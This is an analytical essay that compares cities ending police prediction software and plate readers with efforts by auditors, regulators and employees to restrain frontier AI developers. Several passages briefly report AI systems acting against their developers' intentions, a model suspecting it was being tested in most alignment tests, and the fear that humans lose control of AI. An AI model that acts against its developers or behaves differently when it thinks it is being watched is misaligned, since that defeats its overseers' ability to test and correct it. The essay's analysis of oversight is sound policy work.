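Police in several cities hardly missed their prediction software, but more capable AI will often be harder to give up because it is more useful. General-purpose models write, program and answer questions for people in almost any job, and agents built on them carry out long tasks with little supervision. The police cases only partly show whether governments could restrain such systems, but they range from forecasts that officers ignored to cameras that detectives relied on every day.

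### Five conditions that helped the cities

Five conditions made it easier for a city to end or refuse a system:

1. A single buyer could cancel it.
2. The evidence that it worked was weak.
3. Critics could name people it had harmed.
4. Few other tasks depended on it.
5. The city lost little by abstaining while other cities carried on.

Pasco County's list of likely offenders probably met all five conditions, and ending it still took a lawsuit. San Diego gave up its plate readers even though detectives depended on them. The conditions help, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for ending a program.

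San Diego's council could cut off nearly every officer's access to plate records within a day because the police got them through one system. But a general-purpose model has millions of separate customers, and many of them reach it through software they already own. In Portland, Oregon, the city administration forbade the police to use Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, but the police planned to use it anyway, according to OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026). Only a few companies train the most capable models, though, and each could withdraw a model from all its customers at once. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their sales of facial recognition in 2020, but gave up little revenue by doing so.

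The evidence of benefit is also stronger. Someone who asks a model to write a program can usually tell quickly whether it runs, whereas police departments used PredPol for years without knowing if it worked. The developers seem to benefit too. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. Still, a model that helps programmers may do nothing for a particular city service, so a council can reasonably ask for evidence about each use.

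Named victims have also mattered outside policing. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One recipient whose hours had been cut by the algorithm asked the state to stop using it and return to human assessors. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody at the state could explain the cut, and that the state gave up the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it.

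General-purpose models can harm identifiable people too. But many researchers worry most that humans will lose control of AI systems, a disaster that hasn't happened and so has no victims to name. Near misses may partly take the place of those victims. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions.

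Dependence on AI is growing quickly. Few police tasks depended on PredPol, but organisations are building general-purpose models into many tasks at once. Portland's proposed pause on new AI tools already exempts cybersecurity defences and software that sorts email.

Cities and AI developers differ most in what they lose by abstaining. A city without plate readers does not lose residents to a neighbour that keeps them, but a developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Governments similarly fear losing ground to rival countries. A city that only buys AI, though, still loses fairly little by abstaining. Portland could probably go a year without new tools and lose mainly some convenience.

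### Does reversal get harder as tools work better?

The table lists the police products roughly in order of how useful officers found them, starting with the least useful.

| Product | What police thought of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Place-based prediction | Several departments saw little value in it | PredPol lost 23 of 38 known customers by late 2021 |
| Person-based prediction | Chicago's police let their list go; Pasco's sheriff defended his | Both lists ended and have not returned |
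| Gunshot detection | Chicago's police wanted to keep it | ShotSpotter grew from 88 cities in 2017 to 178 in 2025 |
| Facial recognition search | Officers asked other agencies for searches despite bans | Bans in New Orleans and Virginia lasted less than two years |
| Licence plate readers | San Diego's police credited them with more than 420 arrests | Flock lost about 4 to 6 percent of its police customers in 22 months |

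Cities generally kept the products that police valued, or brought them back sooner. The comparison is rough because the products also differ in age, price and the strength of the company selling them.

San Diego and Chicago complicate this pattern. San Diego's council ended a license plate reader system that even its critics accepted was effective. Chicago's voters asked for the return of gunshot detection, although nobody has shown that it reduced violence there. Residents may have judged each system by whom they expected it to help or harm. Many people in San Diego feared that federal agents would use the plate records against immigrants, while anyone in Chicago who worries about being shot can imagine needing gunshot detection.

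New Bedford, Massachusetts, shows both pressures. Its police chief suspended the use of Flock cameras in August 2026, after an officer was accused of using them to track her former romantic partner. Opponents wanted the cameras removed to restore public trust (Barnes, 2026, *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down*). The council passed a temporary ban, but the mayor vetoed it and proposed his own rules, which he said could be "the national model" (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). A lawyer for the ACLU disagreed. The scandal led to the cameras' suspension, but the mayor still wanted plate readers under new rules.

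A very useful AI system could therefore still lose public support if people thought someone powerful would use it against them. General-purpose models have an advantage over plate readers here, because the people who might suffer from them often use them too. A driver gets no obvious benefit from having a camera record her car.

### What an outside auditor can see and publish

The cities' audits had mixed results, but the auditors had a legal right to information. The Los Angeles inspector general has the same access to police records as the police commission. That right came out of a dispute in which an earlier inspector general, Katherine Mader, resigned under pressure and said the department had restricted her access to records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Seeks to Curb Authority, Access, Inspector General Charges*. Voters then approved a new city charter that strengthened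 the office.

Anthropic itself gave METR access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as "employee-like" and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks there, it held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

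| | Los Angeles inspector general | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | City charter | Agreement with the company |
| Who can stop an inquiry | Police commission, by majority vote | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
| Who must answer the findings | Police chief, to the commission | Nobody with authority over the company |
| Time spent | About seven months | Eleven weeks |

Anthropic could also remove non-public information before publication, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason for secrecy than most police departments could give, because helping rivals move faster might increase the risk METR was studying.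 But the redactions also mean that outsiders can't check the conclusions.

The published evidence doesn't settle how much AI progress has sped up. METR calculated that progress on Anthropic's own index of model ability had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. A reader who has only these numbers could believe that progress has barely sped up or that its speed has almost tripled. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the inspector general published enough detail for readers to find weaknesses in his calculations.

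In September 2026, before the assessment came out, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not restrain the company because it had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. Anthropic could indeed revoke that authority, but the charge that METR lacks independence is harder to reconcile with what it has published. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the next report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

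Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's criticism may have contributed, but the company decided for itself what to concede and when. The Los Angeles police chief had less freedom because he had to answer his inspector general's audit in a memo to a commission with authority over his department, as Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* describes.

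Better access would not solve everything. The inspector general had full access but could not judge PredPol because the records were poor. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one Anthropic model considered this possibility in 96 percent of alignment tests.

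One remedy would be to let a public body see what Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Congress could read the evidence in private, so that people with the power to act on it would see it but Anthropic's rivals would not.

### What cities are trying with newer AI

City councils have begun to apply their methods to general-purpose AI. In November 2026, councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions (Cortez, 2026, *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*). The draft regulates particular uses, so the council would not have to judge the underlying model. An officer's report can become evidence in court, and if a model wrote it, a defence lawyer may find it hard to establish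 which details the officer remembered.

Portland's proposal is much broader. The council president, Jamie Dunphy, wants to stop the city from adopting new AI software for about a year. The city also couldn't renew its current AI trials without an exemption from the council. Dunphy told OPB that the city needs the year "to get our house in order." The council created a data and privacy office in 2025, but the city has not yet hired a director, and Dunphy wants the office running before the city buys more AI.

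Portland already reviews new AI tools, with stricter checks for riskier ones. Dunphy doubts that every department follows the rules, and the police department's plan to use Copilot supports his doubt. The plan also shows the weakness of his proposal, since a department that ignored one prohibition might ignore another. Boston's police have repeatedly bypassed their city's surveillance ordinance.

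The pause would also restrict the expansion of a police trial of a tool that scans suspects' devices for child sexual abuse material, according to The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026). Few councillors would want to defend restricting such a tool, so they would probably exempt it. Each such exemption may be sensible, but the most useful systems are the most likely to get one.

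On 2 December, the council spent almost an hour on the proposal. The meeting summary in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026) lists no vote on the pause, and the measure does not appear to have passed that day.

Even if the pause passes, it will cover only the city government's own AI. Portland has previously gone further with *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, which bans businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. A city can therefore sometimes regulate how private companies use AI within its borders, but it has no practical way to stop a developer elsewhere from training a more capable model.

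### Who has power over developers?

National and international bodies can reach the developers directly. Their powers resemble some of those that worked in the cities, with important differences.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Its subpoena power is similar to an inspector general's right to obtain records, and stronger than METR's access because the companies can't simply withdraw it. The FTC can also sue, and its settlements often bind a company for twenty years, compared with four for Detroit's settlement. But its inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that described a dangerous model honestly would give the FTC much less to object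 to.

The European Commission has a power closer to a state ban. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

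The European market is far larger than any city's, so losing it would hurt a developer more than losing Chicago hurt SoundThinking. But under a European sales ban, the developer could still sell elsewhere and use the model internally. Internal use matters much more for AI than for ShotSpotter's gunshot sensors, which do nothing until they are installed, because a developer can use one model to help build the next.

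The third effort came from inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter resembles a protest campaign, but its signatories know the technology as well as Tim Birch knew police software when he withdrew his own request for PredPol in Oakland. Birch could end that purchase himself, but the employees were asking for tools and agreements that did not yet exist, which no single official could provide by cancelling a contract.

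Johnson and colleagues distinguish between repairing an algorithm, which keeps it in use, and abandoning it. The FTC's inquiry seems likely to lead to repairs, much as Robert Williams's lawsuit did in Detroit. The European Commission could go further by keeping a model off the EU market. The letter calls for control over how fast anyone develops the next system, which had no close parallel in the cities.

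### Can societies decline a technology that pays?

In December 2022, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies often decline technologies despite strong incentives to pursue them. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of people and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Geneticists also paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. Another example, vaccines against strep A bacteria, shows that resisting a technology is not always wise. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines for about thirty years, although the infection killed around half a million people a year. AI Impacts has since collected more cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations".

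The opposing argument is that those who refuse a technology eventually lose out to competitors who adopt it. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued more generally that groups may have real choices about technology, but that economic and military competition pushes whole societies down similar paths over time. A common example is Japan, whose rulers restricted guns for more than two centuries until American warships arrived in 1853. On this view, a city can refuse plate readers because nobody will conquer or bankrupt it for doing so, but a country that refuses powerful AI may face those risks.

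An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Firm A and its rival each decide whether to pause or race to build a more capable model. The table shows how well Firm A does in each case.

| | If racing is safe | If each firm that races costs both firms 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| A pauses, rival races | 1 | −1 |
| A races, rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | −2 |

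If racing is safe, Firm A does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. In the right-hand column, racing is dangerous for everyone, perhaps because a firm might lose control of its model, so Firm A does better by pausing even if its rival races.

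Grace's best reply to the argument from competition is that winning a race to build an AI system its makers cannot control would be bad for the winner too. Competition has also failed to spread some technologies that countries badly wanted. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but many more could have built them. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies helped to dissuade them.

The best reply to Grace is that most of her examples offered no one a quick advantage over a rival. A country that cloned people would wait decades for any benefit, whereas an AI developer may gain within months. Firms also disagree about the danger. A firm that thinks its rivals are careless and its own methods are safe will believe the left-hand column describes its position, and may even decide that racing is the responsible choice, though everyone would be harmed if it were wrong.

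The police cases give Grace some support, since San Diego gave up a useful and profitable product. But the cities were not competing with one another, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected a rival to gain from its restraint.

Both arguments are compatible with a joint pause, which would remove much of the fear of falling behind. Each party would still need to check that the others were complying. City residents can at least look for cameras on their own streets, but outsiders can't see a developer's most important work, which happens on its own computers. Verification would therefore require access that the company could not revoke, and better measurement methods, which Cotra says are missing.
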